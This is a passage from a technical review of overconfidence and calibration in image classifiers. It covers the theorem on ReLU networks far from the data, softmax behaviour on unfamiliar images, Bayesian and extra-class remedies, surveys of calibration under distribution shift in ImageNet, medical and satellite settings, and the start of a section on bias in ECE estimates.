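Measured confidence on unrelated images is often high, but its average is rarely close to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of a standard convolutional network almost always does approach 1 if an input is scaled up without limit. Later papers often cite this theorem in discussing overconfidence on unfamiliar images, although it covers only a small part of the problem.

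### The theorem, step by step

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Between the ReLUs, a network only multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of a ResNet all work this way, while max pooling picks the largest of several such sums.

For any given image, each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and each max-pooling unit picks one particular input. As long as a change to the image does not alter this pattern, the whole network is a single linear formula. The space of all possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit of class k is

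$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where x is the list of pixel values, and the weights v_k and the constant a_k belong to that region.

Now multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α. The inputs αx move outward along a ray. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the winning class k leads any other class j by

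$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays constant. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As every lead grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the larger logit exceeds the smaller by 0.2 times the input's distance from the origin. The confidence is then 0.73 at distance 5 and 0.993 at distance 25. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 would halve the gap between the logits, so the confidence would reach 0.993 at distance 50. With any fixed temperature, the confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows.

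### What the theorem requires

Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. They call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The result holds for almost every direction; the exceptions are those in which two classes tie exactly for the lead. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit.

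The theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Layer normalisation rescales the signals for each input to a standard size, so the logits can't grow without limit. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this growth, because it keeps the logits bounded only for the training data.

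Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, yet both were strongly overconfident on unseen subtypes in the experiments by Su and colleagues. Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. In a two-class network, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995. A network can therefore be badly overconfident without the mechanism in the theorem.

Softmax alone does not cause the effect either. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example. They proved that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

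$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

Here γ sets how fast the terms shrink, and A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances beyond about 2.6. At the time, Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

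### The limited range of pixel values

Real images can be scaled up only until a pixel value reaches the top of the valid range. If values run from 0 to 1, an image that already contains a 1 cannot be scaled up at all. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. The theorem also gives no distance at which the last region begins, and nothing guarantees that a photograph of a house number lies in that region.

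Their scaling test on random noise shows that reaching high confidence may require pixel values far outside the valid range. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for the digit classifier but 28.1 for the network trained on house numbers. When they clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% for each of the four networks tested. However, at the CIFAR-10 network's median factor of 8.1, clipping makes about 88% of the values in uniform noise fully bright, which leaves an almost white picture.

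The theorem also applies to the networks trained to give low confidence on noise, but these behaved very differently within the valid range. The digit classifier's median factor was now 3 × 10¹⁵, and none of its images had a confidence above 95% after the cut. For the CIFAR-10 network, the factor rose to 45.3 and the share of such images fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, though the share was still 50.2% for house numbers. Confidence on valid images therefore depends heavily on training, even when the limit at infinity stays the same.

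### Why confidence often falls on unrelated images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, even though many papers claim it cannot reflect unfamiliarity. They propose two reasons why it does so well.

Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as equally common classes, the training loss is lowest when the last layer's class weight vectors have the same length and spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is then −1/(K−1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Trained networks came reasonably close to this, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in slightly similar directions.

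Spreading the last layer's vectors evenly leaves more room for low confidence between the classes. To test the effect of this spread, the researchers froze the last layer in several arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. Test accuracy was around 99.5% with every arrangement, but only evenly spread vectors and freely learned vectors gave a high AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing.

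The other reason is that training makes the later layers respond to features that separate the training classes. An unrelated image usually has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to point less directly towards any class. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect in a simplified formula:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-L\left(c + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]}$$

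L is the length of the feature vector, and c is the cosine of the angle between it and the nearest class vector. The formula assumes that the class vectors are evenly spread and that the feature vector makes equal angles with all the other class vectors. With ten classes, the confidence is 0.9996 when L = 10 and c = 0.9, and 0.56 when L = 4 and c = 0.5.

The same formula reproduces the behaviour in the theorem, because scaling up an input lengthens its feature vector. Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence are misleading because the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input in two dimensions is to magnify a familiar one, and there are hardly any features to filter. Unrelated photographs differ from the training images in content and aren't magnified copies of them.

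In a more exhaustive test, the researchers trained a convolutional network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels and showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had digit-like features. This supports the idea of a filter, but Hein and colleagues' results on noise showed that confidence doesn't always fall with unfamiliarity.

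Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much two causes contribute when softmax confidence fails to identify unfamiliar images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They then compared how well softmax entropy and a statistical model of where the training images lie in feature space detected the unfamiliar images. If the statistical model did better, they attributed the difference to softmax extrapolation, meaning high confidence in parts of feature space outside the training data, although this difference also includes the effect of overlapping training classes. They attributed the remaining shortfall from a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones.

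| Training images | Loss from extrapolation (AUROC points) | Loss from feature overlap (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table gives 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the scores beside it and the average imply 10.7. Extrapolation, the kind of failure the theorem describes, was a larger cause than overlap for the two simple grey datasets and a smaller one for the three colour datasets. The estimate for overlap is probably too high, because it also includes any errors the statistical model makes. Pearce and colleagues also stress that their results are not evidence about calibration.

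### Remedies with proofs

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights and average the predictions. For two classes, if the lead has mean m and variance s², the confidence is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

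Far from the origin, the mean m and the standard deviation s both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. The confidence then has a limit below 1. The paper proves that this limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where μ is the mean weight vector and λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If the weights are almost fixed in some direction, the bound is close to 1 and guarantees very little. Assuming more uncertainty about the weights in advance lowers confidence far away, but it also lowers confidence near the training data and can make the network underconfident there. The proof covers only two classes and relies on the approximation above.

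*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a random function to each logit to make confidence fall all the way to 1/K. The function has zero mean, and its variance is negligible near the training data but grows with the cube of the distance. Each logit's standard deviation then grows faster than its mean, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation tends to zero. The researchers state that this gives uniform confidence in the limit for any number of classes and leaves the mean prediction unchanged.

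Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logits of the ordinary classes are weighted sums of the features. The extra class's logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights, so it grows faster when the features grow. They prove that no ordinary class can then approach a probability of 1, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, they also prove that the extra class has the highest probability far enough out in almost every direction. An "unknown" class with an ordinary logit has no such guarantee.

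The table applies these remedies to the two-class example, with invented settings. The Bayesian version has a standard deviation of 0.1 times the distance, and the extension adds a variance of 0.01 times the cube of the distance. In the last column, the ordinary logits are plus and minus 0.1 times the distance, and the extra logit is 0.01 times the square of the distance, minus 5.

| Distance | Plain network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian with extension | Leading ordinary class, with extra class added |
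|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0 |

A proof that confidence stays below 1 still allows a confidence of 0.96 on every distant input. The proofs also don't cover images close to the training data, where behavior has to be tested by experiment. Rashid and colleagues therefore train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, and its performance on realistic unfamiliar images depends on that training. An extra class can also cause errors on unseen subtypes, because "unknown" is the wrong answer for a new breed of dog when "dog" is one of the network's classes.

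### Similar images and merged features

A sharp photograph of a new breed may be no further from the training images than a photograph of a familiar breed. In that case, distance can't explain the network's high confidence. One possible explanation is that the network maps different objects to similar features.

Part of this explanation is certain. Two images with the same feature vector get the same logits and therefore the same confidence, so neither temperature scaling nor any other correction based on the last layer's features can give them different confidences.

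Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels causes such merging, but this is a conjecture. Pearce and colleagues measured overlap between unrelated datasets, but they did not compare broad labels with fine ones. Su and colleagues came closest to testing this. In most of their cases, training on fine labels first made little difference to the rise in ECE, so broad labels are unlikely to be the main cause.

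The features also don't fully merge unseen subtypes with familiar ones, since confidence in the same study still separated the two better than chance.

Even complete merging doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. If every picture of a new breed falls among the familiar dogs, the network correctly classifies them all as dogs with high confidence. Overconfidence arises when some of the pictures fall in the wrong class. Suppose 60% of the pictures of a new subtype fall in its own class and 40% in another, all with a confidence of 0.98. Accuracy is then 60% and the ECE is 38 points. Merging explains why confidence stays at 0.98, but not why 40% of the answers are wrong.

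### Thinly sampled classes

Such errors may arise because the network has seen too few examples. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse a model with two classes of unequal size. The feature vectors of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and a linear classifier separates the training examples with the widest possible margin. This resembles the last layer of a network whose earlier layers stay fixed. Because the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, the classifier can label every training example correctly even though the clouds overlap.

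Let the score of an example be positive if the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of examples and features grow together, the scores in each class follow

$$\text{test score} = m + G, \qquad \text{training score} = \max\{\kappa,\; m + G\}$$

where G is a standard normal random number, κ is the margin, and m is the average test score of the class. Training in effect raises every score below the margin to the margin. The average m is lower for the smaller class. Raising the scores of a few examples uses up little of the total distortion that the classifier can achieve, so the boundary ends up closer to the small class.

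Suppose m is 1.9 for the large class and 0.5 for the small one, with a margin of 0.9. All training examples are classified correctly, but the test error rate is 3% for the large class and 31% for the small one. Training has raised the scores of 16% of the training examples in the large class and 66% of those in the small one. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and deer, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18 and 555 images, a tenth of them in the smaller class.

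They prove the inflation for training examples. On test examples, scores are lower in the small class than in the large one. The result therefore explains why a classifier can look reliable on a rare class in training and then fail on it, but not why its confidence would be high when it fails. They attribute the high confidence to a known effect of continued training with log loss, which here keeps lengthening the classifier's weight vector and so scales up every score, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

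The step from this model to unseen subtypes involves claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Training raises more of the small class's scores, and its test error is higher | Proved for two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier |
| The Brier score worsens as the classes become less equal | Proved in the same model, after a correction that equalises the two error rates |
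| Calibration error worsens as the classes become less equal | Simulated, with the same correction |
| Scores follow a similar pattern with more than two classes | Conjecture, supported by two three-class examples |
| Networks are overconfident on unseen subtypes for the same reason | Conjecture, outside the theory |

The simulated result on calibration is weaker evidence than it seems. The correction moves the boundary to where both classes have the same error rate, and the classifier gives the small class a probability of 0.5 there. But if that class makes up 10% of the examples, its true probability there is 0.1. So at least part of the inflation comes from the correction, which ignores how rare the class is.

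The small group in the theory also differs from an unseen subtype. In the model, the small group is a labelled class whose test examples come from the same distribution as its training examples. An unseen subtype has no label of its own and no training examples, and its images may lie elsewhere in feature space. Su and colleagues found that overconfidence on new subtypes fell as training covered more subtypes, even when every class had the same number of images, so unequal class sizes cannot explain that result.

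## Surveys of trained networks and data from the field

Many of the overconfident networks in the experiments were convolutional, but many had also started from random weights and learned from a single dataset, and several of the designs were old. Their poor calibration on unfamiliar images might therefore come from convolution, the training method, or practices common when they were designed. Surveys of trained networks and tests on images from new hospitals, cameras and places can help narrow down the cause. Surveys are weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments because the networks they compare usually differ in several ways at once.

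### The survey of 2021

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, examined whether newer image classifiers still had the poor calibration that Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017. Their published measurements cover 180 models from 16 families. These are the families in the main comparison:

| Family | Design | Training before ImageNet |
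|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | None |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images with hashtags as labels |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled collections |
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither convolutional nor a transformer | Large labelled collections |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images with text |

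CLIP did no training on ImageNet at all and classified the images by matching them with the names of the classes.

On ordinary ImageNet images, BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the 2017 networks. Minderer and colleagues also tested the networks under shift, using corrupted images, a newly collected ImageNet test set, artistic renditions, and photographs selected for their difficulty. Accuracy and calibration generally worsened, but on the corrupted images they worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the convolutional families. This remained true after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under heavy corruption.

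They concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration, and speculated that the spatial assumptions built into convolution were the cause. To rule out the amount of pretraining data as the explanation, they compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small BiT network was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively, and that of a larger one was 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 points. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration, and BiT did not match ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration with any of the three datasets.

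However, these comparisons used ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show whether more pretraining helps when the images change. Even with size and the amount of pretraining ruled out, BiT and ViT differ in other ways, such as the details of their training. The table also shows that both non-convolutional families were pretrained on large labelled collections, so the survey includes no transformer trained on ImageNet alone.

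EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the one convolutional family whose ECE fell as corruption became more severe, because it was strongly underconfident on ordinary images. After temperature scaling removed that underconfidence, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family. Minderer and colleagues therefore did not consider the network better calibrated in general, since its confidence only happened to match its accuracy at a high level of corruption.

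It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence. To test this explanation, the researchers trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

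The survey also compared a more accurate BiT network with a better calibrated one on a task where the user can decline an answer for a fixed penalty. The first had an error rate 8 points lower, and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. As long as the user declined no more than 70% of the answers, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every fixed penalty the researchers tried.

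### Recent networks that start underconfident

Four years later, underconfidence on familiar images was no longer limited to one unusual family of networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* compares six publicly available networks, each from a different family, and divides them into an older and a newer group. In the table, "full ImageNet" means the complete collection of about 14 million images, from which the usual 1,000 classes come.

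| Network | Group | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | The 1,000 classes only |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | The 1,000 classes only |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | Full ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | Full ImageNet with parts of each image hidden, then with labels, then the 1,000 classes |
| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | Full ImageNet with parts of each image hidden, then the 1,000 classes |
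| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional | Full ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes |

On ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 3.8 points. ConvNeXt was underconfident, as were the other two newer networks. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%.

The researchers then tested all six on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five of these came from applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 images chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

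As corruption became more severe, all the networks lost accuracy. ECE rose in the older ones but fell in the newer ones. The newer networks had been underconfident, so their falling accuracy moved closer to their confidence before any overconfidence appeared. On ImageNet-V2, ECE also rose in the older networks, by 1.6 to 5.1 points, and fell in the newer ones, by 2.2 to 3.7 points. On ImageNet-A, the older networks became much worse calibrated, while the newer ones changed little and ConvNeXt improved slightly. ImageNet-A is an unfair test for ResNet-50 because its images were selected to make that design fail.

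The opposite signs on ImageNet-V2 may come only from how the networks were calibrated before the shift. If the newer networks were underconfident in every bin both before and after the shift, and the older ones overconfident, then the signed gap rose by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer networks and by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the newer networks' confidence may have responded no better to the loss of accuracy than the older networks' did.

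Across the full range of shifts, the reliability diagrams show that the newer networks moved less towards overconfidence. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. This suggests an advantage, but a network that loses less accuracy also needs to lower its confidence less, so a smaller change in the gap between confidence and accuracy does not prove that its confidence is more responsive to shift.

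### When recalibration makes matters worse

Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 9.4 to 1.6 points and ViT's from 3.8 to 2.1. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, so scaling raises confidence, including on shifted images, where the initial underconfidence had been useful.

For example, suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on familiar images, and 72% accuracy and 71% confidence on shifted ones. If recalibration raises confidence by 9 points on both, ECE on familiar images can fall from 9 points to zero, while ECE on shifted images rises from 1 point to 8.

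Under the two heaviest levels of corruption, every recalibration method the researchers tried raised EVA's ECE. Temperature scaling added 1.8 points at level 4 and 3.4 at level 5. Recalibration also harmed EVA on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. ConvNeXt still benefited on ImageNet-V2 but got worse on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both, and Swin hardly changed on either.

The harm is relative to the same network without recalibration. Even after recalibration, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. The researchers recommend ConvNeXt and suggest correcting its underconfidence with temperature scaling. This is sensible when most images are familiar or mildly shifted, but their ImageNet-A results are a reason to leave the network uncorrected when severe shift is the main danger.

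More flexible methods did not solve the problem. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves had the lowest ECE on familiar images, but their advantage over temperature scaling shrank as the shift became more severe. For ViT under the heaviest corruption, temperature scaling was better than both.

### The same networks on medical images

*Beyond Overconfidence* also tests whether these results carry over to medicine, using four collections:

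| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four classes |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

The researchers took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks with ImageNet weights and gave each a new last layer. They first trained only this layer, then the whole network, with smaller adjustments to the early layers.

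The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Minderer and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that convolution suits medical images because it responds to local patterns and fine texture, but they did not test this explanation. The breast ultrasound result is less certain than the others because few images were available.

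For the skin lesions, they also tested the networks under shift, using 15 kinds of artificial damage, some specific to the field, such as black corners or writing on the image. ECE now rose with the error rate in all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under shift, while BEiT's rose the least.

The researchers conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on a vast number of similar images, rather than from the architectures. Another explanation is that fine-tuning on skin lesions may have removed the initial underconfidence, so that nothing offset the loss of accuracy. Only the first explanation implies that the networks had lost some real robustness.

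### Two ConvNeXts with opposite faults

In the experiments by Su and colleagues, a ConvNeXt trained from random weights was strongly overconfident on unseen subtypes, with an ECE of about 25 points on ImageNet-25. The pretrained ConvNeXt in *Beyond Overconfidence* was underconfident even under severe shift. Since the two networks share a design, the design cannot be a sufficient cause of either fault. They differ in at least five other respects:

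| | Underconfident ConvNeXt | Overconfident ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Base | Tiny |
| Starting weights | Pretrained on full ImageNet | Random |
| Regularisation | Part of the published network's training recipe | Part of Su and colleagues' own recipe |
| Classes | 1,000 narrow ones | 25 broad ones |
| Unfamiliar images | Damaged, newly collected or unusually difficult | Subtypes missing from training |

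The results don't show how much of the difference comes from each of these causes. Both pretraining and the kind of shift mattered in Su and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, so both are plausible causes for ConvNeXt too, though the sizes of their effects may differ.

The obvious next experiment would be to test the pretrained ConvNeXt on unseen subtypes. These would need to come from another source, because a network pretrained on full ImageNet has probably seen many of the subtypes held out in ImageNet-25.

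### New hospitals, cameras and places

Artificial damage is easy to control but may not resemble what happens when a network moves to a new site. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used eight tasks in which the shift was already present in the data:

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 (two tasks) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
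| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Some places | Other places |
| Objects | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |
| Breast density | One mammography machine | Other machines, and another image type from the first |
| Disease on a chest X-ray | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | EyePACS collection | Two other collections |
| Tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

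They trained six architectures from random weights: four convolutional designs from before 2020, ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer. They also fine-tuned four foundation models on every task and a fifth on the four medical tasks. They used five training methods for each combination of model and task, which produced 420 networks.

In the chest X-ray and eye disease shifts, the equipment, the patients and the frequency of disease all change along with the look of the images. A change in frequency alone can make confidence misleading. For example, a test might be right about 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, and always report a confidence of 0.90. If the share of patients who are ill falls from half to a tenth, the share of its "ill" answers that are right falls from 90% to 50%, even though each image looks as familiar as before. The test's ECE is zero in both cases because 90% of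 its answers overall are still right.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on familiar and shifted images, both before and after recalibration. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

Among the training methods, the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation (a penalty for very confident outputs) gave the best calibration without recalibration after training. For networks trained from scratch, it gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as reliable alone. With recalibration, none of the special training methods was consistently better than ordinary log loss.

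The most effective correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. The researchers added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out images, gave each texture a target of equal probabilities for all classes, and fitted the temperature on the mixture. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. It worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted images.

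Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the temperature, and the log loss on the textures is lowest when the temperature is very high. Adding textures therefore raises the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every kind of image without making the network better at recognising unfamiliar ones. This would explain why the correction often worsened calibration on familiar images.

Roschewitz and colleagues recommend a different procedure for ensembles. Combining networks in groups of three improved calibration under shift with every correction they used. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted images when they applied it to each member before averaging, but it tended to work better on familiar images when they applied it once to the average. Adding textures often harmed the ensembles, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence. The best results overall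 came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each member scaled separately.

This advice can be reconciled with the harm that recalibration did to EVA if the effect depends on whether recalibration raises or lowers confidence. When a shift causes overconfidence, scaling that lowers confidence tends to help, and scaling that raises it tends to hurt. Temperature scaling lowers confidence if the fitted temperature is above 1 and raises it if the temperature is below 1.

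### Satellite images under simulated cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* examined 152 papers on foundation models for satellite images and found none that measured calibration in this sense. It then tested 16 image encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random, untrained filters. The researchers froze the encoders and trained only a linear last layer for each of four classification tasks.

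The images were real, but the shifts were not: software added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. These results are therefore closer to the corruption experiments than to field data. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks, without recalibration:

| Encoder | Design | Clean | Cloud, level 3 | Noise, level 3 | Blur, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 3.9 | 30 | 56 | 8 |
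| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 3.0 | 27 | 44 | 8 |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 4.4 | 27 | 48 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 4.8 | 26 | 28 | 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 2.4 | 28 | 59 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 2.0 | 21 | 43 | 4 |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | 6.4 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Average of eight satellite encoders | | 3.4 | 40 | 69 | 17 |

Almost all of the 16 encoders became overconfident. Their average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% under level 3 cloud and to 15% under level 3 noise. When accuracy is that low, an overconfident network can have a very high ECE. Under blur, average accuracy was still 66%, and ECE rose much less.

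Convolutional encoders were not consistently better or worse than the others here. ConvNeXt-L was among the best under noise, but its ECE reached 52 points under the heaviest cloud, despite pretraining on a large collection. Encoders trained on satellite images did worse on average than those trained on ordinary photographs, at every level of every kind of damage. On clean images, the two groups had equal accuracy and calibration.

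The researchers hypothesise that the satellite encoders' features change too little when an image is damaged, so the last layer's confidence stays high. On a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the images in feature space has not changed, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 under damage and the others 0.61. But Panopticon, a satellite encoder, had stable features and the fewest confident mistakes. The researchers also point out that training on ordinary photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, and that the two groups differ in size and design.

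Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. At level 3, the rank correlation between the clean and cloudy orders was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of encoders kept their order. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, the networks that did best on ordinary ImageNet images also did best under shift. All the encoders here had a clean ECE between 2 and 7 points, so small differences determined their order on clean images.

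Temperature scaling fitted on clean images changed the average ECE under level 3 cloud by no more than about 1 point, both for the satellite encoders and for those trained on photographs. But it lowered the ECE of one satellite encoder, Prithvi, by 6.6 points and raised that of Swin-Tiny by 6.9. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had been the best calibrated encoder under cloud and one of the worst on clean images. It was probably underconfident at first, like EVA, so correcting it on clean images removed its advantage under cloud.

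Two other remedies also had drawbacks. Averaging five separately trained last layers helped some encoders and harmed others. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

The researchers also tested whether users could avoid mistakes by setting aside the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy fell to almost nothing under heavy damage. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because if only 15% of answers are right, removing a tenth of all answers can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%. The area between the risk-coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ranking is better evidence because it accounts for the fall in accuracy. It grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under level 3 cloud, so low confidence had become a much less reliable sign of a mistake.

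### Convolution, training or era

The date of a design explains little by itself. *Beyond Overconfidence* counts ViT and Swin, both from 2021, among the "older" designs and ConvNeXt and BEiT, both from 2022, among the "newer" ones. Each group contains one convolutional network and two transformers, so the use of convolution can't explain the difference between the groups. Architecture may still matter when training is the same, as the comparison of BiT and ViT suggests, but the medical results show that its effect can reverse from one task to another.

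The evidence that training affects calibration is stronger because some comparisons come close to isolating it. Roschewitz and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained from random weights and the other starting from DINOv2, a foundation model trained on unlabelled images. The pretrained one was better calibrated, so size is an unlikely explanation for the advantage of foundation models. But pretraining combines more images, more training steps and a different learning task, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

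Factors other than the amount of data probably matter too. ViT-B/16 and BEiT-B/16 are closely related transformers, and both were trained on full ImageNet, yet ViT's ECE rose on ImageNet-V2 while BEiT's fell. BEiT had an extra training stage in which it learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and the two may also have been regularised differently. Minderer and colleagues showed with label smoothing that changing the training targets alone can make a network underconfident, but nobody has shown that this is why BEiT or ConvNeXt is underconfident.

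More surveys of this kind would not separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training, because researchers usually change both at once. Six published networks, one from each family, also cannot show how much calibration varies between training runs of the same design. A direct test would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer, each with and without pretraining and with and without label smoothing, repeat all eight combinations from several starting points, and test them on the same shifts. *Beyond Overconfidence* calls for a similar study but leaves it to others because it would require very large-scale training.

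## Simulations with known probabilities: errors in the ECE estimate

Every ECE figure from a real network is an estimate from a limited number of labelled images. A label shows whether an answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right, so nobody can check the estimate against the true calibration error. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probabilities, so the true calibration error is known and any difference between it and the estimate is an error in the estimate.

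Such errors could distort comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar images. The two test sets often differ in size, and the network's confidence scores are usually distributed differently on each. Either difference can change the ECE estimate even when calibration is the same.

### A perfectly calibrated network with a calibration error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built their simulations from two curves. One shows how often each confidence level occurs, and the other shows the true accuracy at each level. They fitted both curves to the published outputs of ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The true calibration error can be calculated exactly from the two curves.

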